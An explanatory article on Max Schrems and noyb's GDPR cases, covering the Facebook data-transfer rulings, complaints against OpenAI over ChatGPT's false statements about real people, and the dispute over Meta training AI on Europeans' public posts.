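# Max Schrems and noyb's GDPR challenges to OpenAI and Meta's AI training

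## Max Schrems, noyb and the GDPR rules they use

Max Schrems is an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner. Since 2011 he has taken technology companies to regulators and courts over their use of Europeans' data. He runs noyb, a non-profit organisation in Vienna whose name stands for "none of your business". It relies mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

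Since 2024 noyb has used the GDPR against companies that build or use artificial intelligence. It has filed complaints against OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and it contests Meta's use of Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. It has also filed a smaller complaint about the dating app Bumble, and it campaigns against the Digital Omnibus, a proposed EU law that would ease the use of personal data for AI. The GDPR has no rules specific to language models, but noyb argues that a chatbot is one more way of using personal data, subject to the same duties as a customer file. The journalist David Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'*, thought that OpenAI should worry about an opponent with Schrems's record in court but added that GDPR enforcement moves slowly, and Schrems's career supports both points.

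### The Facebook cases

As a law student, Schrems spent a semester at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley, where one of Facebook's privacy lawyers spoke to his class. The talk surprised him enough that he wrote his term paper on how little the company knew of European privacy law. He then used his right under that law to ask Facebook for its records on him, and received a CD with more than 1,200 pages of data. In 2011 he filed a first round of complaints with the regulator now called the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland, where Facebook had its European headquarters. They had some effect, as Facebook deleted some files and disabled its facial recognition software after an audit, but Schrems never received a formal decision. He withdrew the complaints in 2014, objecting that the regulator had refused for years to issue one and had kept the files and Facebook's counterarguments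 from him.

By then he had a bigger case under way. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed that the National Security Agency was obtaining data from American technology companies. EU law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it stays adequately protected, and the European Commission had decided in 2000 that US companies following the Safe Harbor principles met that condition. Schrems asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook's transfers to the US. The regulator rejected the complaint as "frivolous and vexatious". He challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

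The Court declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid on 6 October 2015. The scheme let US authorities override its protections and gave Europeans no legal means to see, correct or erase the data those authorities held about them. It also restricted the powers of national regulators. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Press Release No 117/15* (2015) that only the Court can strike down an EU act, but a regulator that receives a complaint may examine a transfer even where the Commission has already approved the destination. The Irish regulator had therefore been free to investigate.

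The EU and the United States replaced Safe Harbor with a new deal, Privacy Shield, and Schrems resubmitted his complaint. On 16 July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield too. It found that US surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary. Privacy Shield had added an ombudsperson to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance, but the Court found that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence services, so Europeans still had no equivalent of a court to turn to. The judgment let companies keep using standard contracts to transfer data, but required regulators to halt transfers where the receiving country's law made the contract ineffective.

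Schrems's complaints had twice removed the legal basis for data transfers by thousands of companies. But most litigation of this kind happens outside the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The legal scholar Elaine Fahey notes that Schrems has brought a fairly modest number of cases there, and noyb even fewer. It was also hard for an individual to act for many people at once. When Schrems sued Facebook in Vienna in 2014, he had to cap participation at 25,000 users within six days, and the Austrian courts then refused to let him combine their claims.

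### How noyb brings a case

Schrems co-founded noyb in June 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, to provide the support he had lacked when he filed complaints alone. noyb says companies ignore strict privacy laws because individuals find them too complicated and expensive to enforce. Article 80(1) GDPR lets a person authorise a suitable non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. In practice, noyb's lawyers often find the violation themselves or follow up a tip. They draft the complaint, choose which authority to send it to, and publish it with a press release.

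noyb's *How We Work* distinguishes enforcement actions, where the organisation considers the law clear but ignored, from standard-setting cases, where it wants a high court or European body to settle a disputed point. The AI complaints have elements of both, because the duty to keep data accurate is old but how it applies to a system that composes sentences word by word is unsettled. When choosing where to file, noyb looks at court fees, processing times and the authority's expertise. Because it depends largely on donations, it also prefers large targets and cases it expects to win, so its successes are a poor guide to how an ordinary person's complaint would fare.

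noyb is small compared with its opponents. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it had 20 team members and an income of about €1.56 million, and Schrems works unpaid as its managing director. Its website listed 890 cases in late October 2026, of which 408 were pending. noyb says its work has led to €2 billion in fines, though many remain unpaid pending appeals. According to its own analysis, only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and in Ireland the figure was 0.26%.

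### The rules the cases turn on

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It doesn't have to be secret or correct. A wrong date of birth attached to someone's name is still that person's data. The *controller* is the company or body that decides why and how to use the data, and it is responsible for that use under the GDPR. Large providers sometimes dispute that they are the controller. When a pupil asked for the data that Microsoft 365 Education had collected, Microsoft referred the pupil to the school, which had almost no access to it. The Austrian authority ordered Microsoft to hand over the data.

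Under the *accuracy principle* in Article 5(1)(d), a controller must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have errors corrected. Article 15 gives them a right of *access*, which entitles them to a copy of their data and to know its source, its recipients and why it is used, normally within a month. Access tends to come first in a dispute, because people can hardly contest a record they have not seen. It can also take years. Schrems sued Meta for his complete data in 2014, and the Austrian Supreme Court did not order the company to provide it until December 2025.

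A controller also needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds in Article 6, before it uses personal data. The two that matter here are *consent* and *legitimate interest*. Consent must be free, informed, active and given beforehand. Legitimate interest requires no agreement, but the use of the data must be necessary for that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh the interest. noyb illustrates the difference with a bank's security camera. A thief would never consent to being filmed, but the bank has a good reason to film. People have a right under Article 21 to object when a company relies on legitimate interest.

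Article 9 sets a stricter rule for *special category data*, such as information about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. It forbids using such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, so a legitimate interest is not enough. The category is broad. In a December 2025 complaint, for example, noyb argued that TikTok had received such data just by learning that a man used Grindr, a gay dating app.

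An authority can fine a company that breaches these rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to erase data or stop using it, which could well do more harm than the fine if the company has already trained a model on that data.

### From Vienna to Dublin

Suppose a nurse in Vienna asks a chatbot about herself and gets a false answer that she has a criminal conviction. With her authorisation, noyb files a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority, the DSB. If the company behind the chatbot were Austrian, the DSB would have to decide within six months. But the company has its main EU establishment in Dublin, so the complaint goes to the Irish authority. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop*, the authority of the country where a company has its main establishment leads the case, so the company deals with one regulator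 instead of one in every member state.

A complaint can first be delayed before it reaches the authority that will handle it. In August 2021 noyb filed a complaint in Vienna against the Belgian broadcaster VRT, but Austria's data protection authority (DSB) did not pass it on until 2023, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint* (2026). Individual complaints to the DSB from within Austria have since risen from 2,389 in 2023 to 5,300 in 2025, when it completed 3,403, according to eh.at's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*.

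The DPC in Dublin becomes the lead authority. It investigates, hears both sides and writes a draft decision. The GDPR requires it to do so "without delay" but sets no deadline, and a complaint can wait longest at this stage. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

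The DPC then sends its draft to the other authorities concerned, including the DSB, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects a well-founded objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can extend this by another month. If it still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to do so by simple majority. The Board's deadlines start only once the file is complete, so the whole dispute can take longer. In the VRT case, the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2026* (2026) shows that Austria objected in September 2025, the file was complete at the end of March 2026, and the Board decided less than two months later.

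The lead authority must follow the Board's ruling, but it can challenge the ruling in court. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Facebook forced users to agree to its use of their data. The DPC issued a draft decision in 2021, other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the Board told the DPC to investigate Facebook's use of sensitive data as well. The DPC sued the Board instead. In January 2025 the EU's General Court held that the Board may overrule a national regulator and order fresh investigations, as reported in The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025). The DPC therefore still had to carry out that part of the investigation, more than six and a half years after the complaint.

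Companies can now delay cases at this stage too. Privacy World's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) describes a February 2026 Court of Justice judgment that allows a company to challenge the Board's ruling directly. The national decision can also be appealed. If the nurse loses, she can go to the Austrian courts. A new EU regulation on GDPR procedure will apply from April 2027 and is supposed to speed up such cases, but noyb expects it to add complexity. Suing the company directly avoids the cross-border procedure but costs more.

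### Whose complaint is it?

The VRT case reached the Board because of an objection to noyb's general method. The complaint, about the broadcaster's cookie banner, was one of hundreds that noyb had prepared with software that scanned websites for unlawful banners. The complainant was a noyb trainee. The Belgian authority proposed to dismiss the case as an abuse of the right to complain. It argued that noyb had picked the targets and then found a person to act for, when the person should have come to noyb.

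Article 80(2) GDPR lets member states allow organisations to complain without acting for an individual, but neither Austria nor Belgium has done so. On the Belgian view, noyb was recruiting complainants to obtain a power that both legislatures had withheld. A Brussels appeal court had already found abuse in a similar noyb case, against the publisher Mediahuis, in March 2025.

The Austrian authority disagreed. It argued that where a country has not used Article 80(2), an organisation like noyb can do little except investigate first and file afterwards. Evidence of a cookie banner also has to be collected during the visit, as screenshots and log files, and few visitors would think to do this.

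On 28 May 2026 the EDPB sided with Austria. EU law recognises an abuse only if the purpose of a rule has gone unfulfilled despite formal compliance and someone intended to gain an improper advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. The EDPB accepted as obvious that noyb had played a leading role in an organised project. But the purpose of the rules is to let people complain with an organisation's help, and that had happened. The authority alleging abuse must prove it, and Belgium had no concrete evidence that noyb was pursuing the interests of its board or donors instead of the complainant's. Nobody had asked for compensation either, which distinguished the case from one two months earlier in which the Court of Justice accepted that a request for data can be abusive if its aim is to manufacture a claim for damages.

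This reasoning answers the charge of bad faith better than the argument from Article 80(2), which the Board did not address directly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, warns that any activist group can now copy the model on an industrial scale. That may be right, and mass filings do compete with other people's complaints for overstretched authorities' time. But whether a banner is lawful doesn't depend on who notices it. The objection is also much weaker against a complainant who found the problem unprompted, like the Norwegian in one of the OpenAI cases who asked ChatGPT about himself.

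The Belgian authority formally took up the VRT complaint on its merits on 9 July 2026, almost five years after noyb filed it. If the authority finds against VRT, the broadcaster can appeal to the same Brussels court that ruled against noyb in the Mediahuis case.

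## The complaints against OpenAI over false statements about people

noyb's two complaints against OpenAI concern a wrong birthday and an invented double murder. noyb makes the same legal claim in both: a company whose product generates statements about people must be able to correct the false ones, and if it can't, it may not generate such statements at all.

### A public figure's birthday

noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian authority, the DSB, on 29 April 2024. The complainant was a public figure whose date of birth was not available online. ChatGPT kept guessing it and kept getting it wrong, when it could have replied that it didn't know. noyb does not name the complainant, but Schrems confirmed to Fortune that it was him.

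On 4 December 2023 he had asked OpenAI for access to his data and for the erasure of the false date. OpenAI replied that it could filter prompts containing his name, but that this would block everything about him. OpenAI had no way to correct an individual fact. It also argued that blocking everything would infringe the freedom to inform the public about a public figure. In response to the access request, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data ChatGPT used, its sources or its recipients, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024).

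noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf answered the point about correction bluntly: "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." On access, she said OpenAI could clearly have kept records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources. OpenAI's argument about freedom of information is better, but it only counts against one remedy. The public may have an interest in reading about Schrems, but it has none in reading the wrong birthday. noyb had not asked the DSB for a total block anyway. It wanted an investigation, an order to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and a fine.

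The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes OpenAI's later reply to another person, who had asked for all the personal data used to train its models. OpenAI said that it does not link its training text to identities and has no index of people like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of this person's, but such a search would miss other mentions of them. This is a fair explanation for not supplying a complete copy, but a weaker excuse for withholding sources, because a company can record which websites it collected text from without indexing the people on them.

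### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

noyb (2025) filed the second complaint on 20 March with Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no public role and no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. Holmen, their father, had received 21 years in prison, Norway's maximum sentence, for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

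The crime was invented, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the gap between their ages resembles the one in the story. These details make the error worse because they help acquaintances recognise him and give readers who know them to be true more reason to believe the rest. Holmen feared what would happen if the text circulated in his home town. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a template answer.

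noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the text and to fine-tune its model, which means training it further so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

OpenAI's terms warn that output may be wrong about real people. noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That goes too far, because the warning admits only that errors occur, and Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to correct errors, which implies that some will occur. OpenAI must still correct them, though, and the warning does not do that.

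By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had also released a model that searches the web. noyb accepted that ChatGPT was now less likely to repeat the story, but objected that the original conversation still existed. That is a smaller grievance than a chatbot accusing Holmen of murder whenever someone asks about him. The request for fine-tuning matters more, because a web search adds material to the user's question without changing what the model has learned.

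### Is an invented statement personal data?

noyb's accuracy argument has four steps. ChatGPT's text about Schrems or Holmen is personal data. The text is false. OpenAI, as the controller, must therefore erase or correct it. If OpenAI has no technical means of doing so, its processing is unlawful, and it can't plead that the law does not suit the technology. Nobody disputes that the two statements were false, but critics have attacked the rest of the argument.

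Personal data need not be true. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks asked whether the term includes everything a chatbot makes up about someone. Developers use "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The model composes this statement itself rather than reproducing an error in the training data. In their view, whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

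Under that test, a short story in which a user casts a neighbour as a murderer would probably not be data about the neighbour. The outputs in both of noyb's cases are data about the people they describe, because a birth date and a biography are statements of fact. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's general disclaimer which sentences to doubt, though OpenAI might reply that it marks all output as possibly invented. The story about Holmen also included specific details, including a town, a month and a prison term.

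Soon after the Austrian complaint, Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* raised a cruder objection, comparing ChatGPT to a friend who guesses someone's birthday wrong. No one would accuse the friend of violating privacy or demand that they memorise the right date. The comparison fails because the GDPR exempts individuals acting for purely personal reasons, but not a company that offers guesses as a commercial service.

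In Canada, OpenAI similarly argued that privacy law does not apply to output that users create for personal or domestic purposes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators rejected this argument in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), because the exemption protects individuals, not organisations engaged in commerce. Their decision doesn't bind European authorities, but the GDPR draws the same distinction.

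### Is there anything in the model to correct?

Techdirt also argued that OpenAI has nothing to correct, because ChatGPT composes its answers instead of looking them up in a database. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, develops a legal version of this argument, starting from how a model handles text. Software first splits the text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word, and converts them into numbers. During training, the model learns how these tokens relate to one another in different contexts.

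The name Mia Müller, for instance, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has learned that "ller" is more likely in some contexts to follow "Mü" than "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort, but it has no entry for Mia Müller. The EU Court of Justice has treated identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those refer to a particular person or that person's property. Word fragments do not, so the authority concludes that a language model stores no personal data.

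Researchers have extracted training text from models, including information about people. The Hamburg authority doubts that this changes the legal position, because the attacks take expertise, money and access to the original training data, and may be illegal. Holmen, however, got his home town and the number of his sons just by asking a plain question. This could be chance, since invented text sometimes matches reality and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. But if the details came from the training data, the model had retained something about him that anyone could retrieve. The EDPB was less categorical than the Hamburg authority in December 2024, when it said that authorities must assess case by case whether a model is anonymous.

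noyb can lose this dispute and still win its cases. The Hamburg authority accepts that people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's output. It denies only that these rights, and the accuracy principle itself, apply to the model. One of its examples is close to noyb's complaints: someone enters their own name into a company's chatbot, receives false information and is entitled to have it corrected. On this view Holmen could insist that ChatGPT stop calling him a murderer, but could not insist on fine-tuning. OpenAI could use a filter instead.

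### What counts as a reasonable step?

In Schrems's case, OpenAI's filter was too broad and a precise correction was supposedly impossible. Under Article 5(1)(d), whether data are inaccurate depends partly on the purpose for which the company uses them, so ChatGPT's purpose matters.

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which had coordinated national investigations since 2023, considered this in a May 2024 report. According to William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model, not to provide accurate information. But it also thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's output about people as accurate, so OpenAI could not dismiss the problem by calling ChatGPT a text generator.

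The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users explicitly that ChatGPT's text may be biased or made up. But according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024), it considered such transparency measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* highlights the taskforce's observation that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when correction is too difficult.

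The taskforce came close to agreeing with the last step of noyb's argument, writing that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* said this could have far-reaching consequences. The taskforce's views were preliminary, and national investigations were still under way.

Whether OpenAI has broken the GDPR's accuracy rule depends on what the rule requires, and noyb reads it very strictly. De Graaf said that a system which cannot produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Taken literally, this would stop every language model from answering questions about living people, because none is free of errors. Article 5(1)(d) seems less strict, because its wording assumes that some data will be inaccurate.

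But even the milder reading is awkward for OpenAI, because it could stop ChatGPT from giving wrong birthdays without teaching it the right ones. It could train the model to respond that it doesn't have the information, and noyb criticized ChatGPT for inventing a date instead of doing this. OpenAI already trains its models to avoid answering requests for private or sensitive information, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, so it can probably also train them not to guess at birthdays or criminal records. The training might not work every time, but the law requires only reasonable steps.

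In 2024 noyb supported its case with a New York Times report that chatbots invented information between 3% and 27% of the time. Those figures are for chatbots of that period and don't show how often current models invent information. An average error rate would not decide these complaints, because each person has a right to correction, and Holmen would have the same claim even if the chatbot were right about everyone else.

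### Both complaints go to Dublin

noyb wanted the Austrian and Norwegian authorities to decide these cases themselves. It asked the DSB not to apply the one-stop-shop. The DSB tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. A month later OpenAI sent the complainant an answer to the access request, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the DSB concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units on 20 January 2025. That is the last entry in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

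In Norway noyb tried harder to keep the case away from Dublin. It named only OpenAI's American company as the respondent and called the Irish office "probably just a pro forma office". The office was in a shared building that offers cheap space to new businesses. noyb found 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support, and argued that the decisions about the model came from the United States. It suspected that OpenAI had opened the office after trouble with the Italian regulator to benefit from the DPC's inaction. The argument failed, and by 30 June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, with no newer entry.

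The DPC can also close a complaint without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. The person who asked for their training data had complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023. A year later OpenAI sent them a copy of the personal data it held, and they replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI then explained the missing index and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The DPC asked the complainant to say if they were unhappy with the outcome, received no reply, and recorded the complaint as amicably resolved in May 2025. noyb would probably reply to such a letter, so its complaints are less likely to be closed this way.

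### Italy's fine and the Rome court

Only Italy's authority reached a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Poland's regulator had taken up a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details, and authorities in Spain, France and Germany had opened investigations. But by March 2026 none had published a final decision about the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

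The Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. It suspended the ban in April on conditions that included letting people have their data corrected and erased (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign (Garante Privacy, 2024, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*). It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach, to identify a legal basis before it trained its models, to inform people properly, to check users' ages and to run an earlier information campaign. None of these violations concerned accuracy, so the fine would not have resolved noyb's main question even if it had been upheld.

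It was not upheld. OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the DPC did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante believed it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and it sent the DPC only the matters it considered ongoing.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this division on 18 March and annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing violations. The Garante read this as excluding violations that had ended, but the judge read "mainly" as allowing the rule to cover both. She also objected that an authority would have to decide whether a violation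 had ended, which is part of the merits, before it knew whether it had jurisdiction. The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged violations. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the DPC to take them over. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that was already over. If they are right, a foreign company could launch across Europe and open an office once regulators respond, and nobody could punish it for what it did before.

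That gap should matter less for noyb's complaints. Schrems made his access request before the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary, but a failure to answer such a request arguably continues until the company answers it. Holmen is asking for a change in how the model behaves from now on.

The judgment is more of a setback for noyb's claim that the Irish office was a formality, though the court accepted the DPC's recognition without asking how many people worked in Dublin or who made decisions about the model. The Garante had given the court no reason to ask, since it agreed that the DPC had been the lead authority since February 2024. noyb had cited the Garante in support of its claim because the Garante opened an investigation of OpenAI's video generator Sora in March 2024 without using the one-stop-shop.

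noyb does have some law on its side. The EDPB said in February 2024 that a company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if that office decides how and why to use the data and can put those decisions into effect. The Rome court called the Irish subsidiary OpenAI's "single" establishment and did not apply that test. A higher court could still look into the matter. The Garante could still have appealed to Italy's Court of Cassation in June 2026, according to PPC Land, and Christakis and Monga think the question of pre-establishment conduct should go to the EU Court of Justice.

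## Consent or legitimate interest: Meta's AI training and Bumble's chat suggestions

noyb's complaints against OpenAI concern what comes out of a model. Its dispute with Meta is about what goes in: may a company train AI on people's posts unless they object, or must it ask them first? Meta offers an opt-out and claims a legitimate interest. Schrems says the GDPR requires an opt-in.

### The 2024 plan and the pause

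In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its language model on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The company said it needed these posts to reflect the "languages, geography and cultural references" of its European users, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Around the start of June it notified users of a new privacy policy, due to take effect on 26 June.

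On 6 June noyb (2024) announced complaints in eleven countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. The complaints alleged breaches of ten GDPR articles. noyb argued that Meta had no legal basis, could not separate sensitive data from the rest and had not explained what the AI was for. Meta's objection form required users to log in and give personal reasons. Because Meta offered no way to remove data after training, noyb invoked the urgency procedure in Article 66, which lets authorities outside Ireland order a provisional halt and the EDPB decide for the whole EU.

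noyb described a much broader plan than the DPC did. It read the new policy as covering almost everything Meta had collected since 2007, public or not, including data from dormant accounts, and as allowing its use for any "AI technology". The DPC's account mentions only adults' public content. noyb had reason to attack the policy's wording, since a company can later use whatever rights it has reserved, but the project that Meta had put to the regulator was narrower.

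Meta paused the project that same month. It is hard to say how much noyb contributed, because the DPC had raised its own concerns and a German consumer group had sent a warning letter. Meta told users it was responding to regulators' feedback. The DPC went further against X in August, asking the Irish High Court to stop the company from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

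The DPC also asked the EDPB in September for a formal opinion on AI models, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training a model on personal data, which weakened noyb's claim that the law requires consent. But it set only general criteria and left authorities to apply them. They should ask, for example, whether anonymised or artificially generated data would be enough, and whether people could reasonably expect the training. Those expectations depend partly on whether people's posts were public, their privacy settings and their relationship with the company.

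### Training begins in May 2025

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI on 27 May. The data included everything adults had posted publicly since opening their accounts, including comments, photos, videos and profile pictures, as well as their activity in public groups and their reviews on Facebook Marketplace over the same period. Meta would also use people's conversations with its AI. Foo reports in *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* that Meta excluded private messages and the accounts of under-18s.

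Meta had changed its plan since the previous summer. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps, longer notice, removal of some identifying details from the training data, and filters on the model's output. The DPC required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards worked. It did not forbid the training, which is different from approving it. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* says of a similar programme that the regulator "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of people's data, even though it saw no need to intervene further.

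Meta's opponents had about six weeks to challenge its AI training. On 12 May, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. Two days later, noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter threatening a lawsuit and gave it until 21 May to answer. Meta rejected the accusations and called itself "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). The data protection authority in Hamburg opened urgent proceedings to block training on Germans' data for at least three months, Taylor Wessing (2025) reported.

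The Cologne court rejected the consumer group's application on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later. That ended the 2024 pause, although some reports still describe Meta as barred from using Europeans' posts.

### The three-step test

The EU Court of Justice tests a claim of legitimate interest by asking whether the interest is lawful, whether using the data is necessary for it, and whether people's rights outweigh it. The Cologne court applied all three tests to Meta's AI training in a judgment published by the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Because the case was urgent, the court examined the facts only summarily, asked what was more likely than not, and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice.

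Meta passed the first step easily. A commercial interest can be legitimate if it is specific and real, and Meta had described an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays and draft texts. Schrems objects that the Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, so Meta should not be able to rely on it for AI. But that judgment helps him more at the third step. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) pointed out in a letter to Meta that the company lost that case notably because users could not reasonably expect their data to be used that way.

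At the second step, Meta had to prove necessity. Schrems says the company could simply ask people. noyb estimated that Meta had 400 million users and argued that 10% of them, or 40 million people, would be enough to learn European languages. It added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without access to social media data. The German consumer group proposed using anonymised or artificial data, or only people's conversations with Meta's AI. Meta replied that no less intrusive method would work as well, especially for learning regional customs.

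The court sided with Meta. It found no sufficiently reliable alternative, and thought that collecting text from the open web would be more intrusive because Meta's safeguards would not apply there. The court's reasoning answers the comparison with OpenAI and Mistral, whose success doesn't show that they could build a regionally adapted assistant. But it also lets a company define its purpose so that only its own users' data will serve it. It also isn't obvious why learning regional customs requires everyone's posts. noyb offered no evidence for its 10% figure, but Meta had the burden of proving necessity.

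### What users could expect

The third step depends mainly on what people could reasonably expect when Meta collected their data and on how seriously the training affects them. The court held that users had to expect AI training from 26 June 2024, the starting date Meta had announced and then withdrawn. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025. That date seems more realistic, because someone who had just read that Meta was postponing its plan had little reason to expect their next post to be used for training.

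The court agreed with Meta's critics that users had no such expectation for older posts, which cover most of Facebook's history. Few people knew at the time what training an AI meant, and agreeing to let a social network improve its products does not suggest that it will build a separate model for anyone to use.

The court allowed Meta to use the old posts anyway. They were already public and could be found with search engines, so the court expected little additional harm from disclosure. Users could also make them private or object, and the court found the form simple and the notice period long enough. It gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. The case for using old posts therefore depends heavily on whether the opt-out reached the people who had written them.

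noyb (2025) commissioned a survey that bears on this. The Gallup Institute questioned 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and noyb published the results in August 2025. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, and 27% had never heard of the plan. Of the Instagram users, 40% remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

The 7% figure is less useful to noyb than it looks, because the legal test is what people could expect, and people often expect things they don't want. The figure also casts doubt on whether 10% would have agreed, though more might agree if Meta promised to anonymise their posts. The figures on the notifications are stronger evidence. Many people forget messages they have read, but if more than a quarter of users knew nothing of the plan even after wide press coverage, the opt-out did not protect them. noyb's estimate that at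 least 68 million people in the EU were unaware is weaker, because it applies a German result to the whole EU, and 27% of the 274 million users noyb counts would be 74 million.

### Sensitive data and other people's posts

Suppose a woman publicly posts a photo of her brother in a hospital bed. The photo contains special category data because it reveals something about his health. If she posted about her own illness, Meta could rely on an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the court held that she cannot waive her brother's protection. He also can't use the objection form for her account, even if he has his own account. Schools and clubs cannot object for their pages, which may include photos of children.

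The court acknowledged all this and still let the training proceed. For ordinary information about other people, it relied on Meta's safeguards and the likelihood that a detail mentioned only once would disappear in the mass of training data. That reasoning is weaker for a person who appears in hundreds of posts.

Sensitive data was a harder problem. In its 2023 judgment on Meta's advertising, the Court of Justice had said that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and cannot separate its contents, a single sensitive item brings the entire set under the ban unless an exception applies. The Cologne court was certain that Meta's data contained such items. But it drew on a 2019 judgment on search engines to hold that the ban would apply to data about the brother only after he asked for its removal, at least where Meta was not looking for sensitive information. It also argued that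 a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, which the AI Act's legislators cannot have intended.

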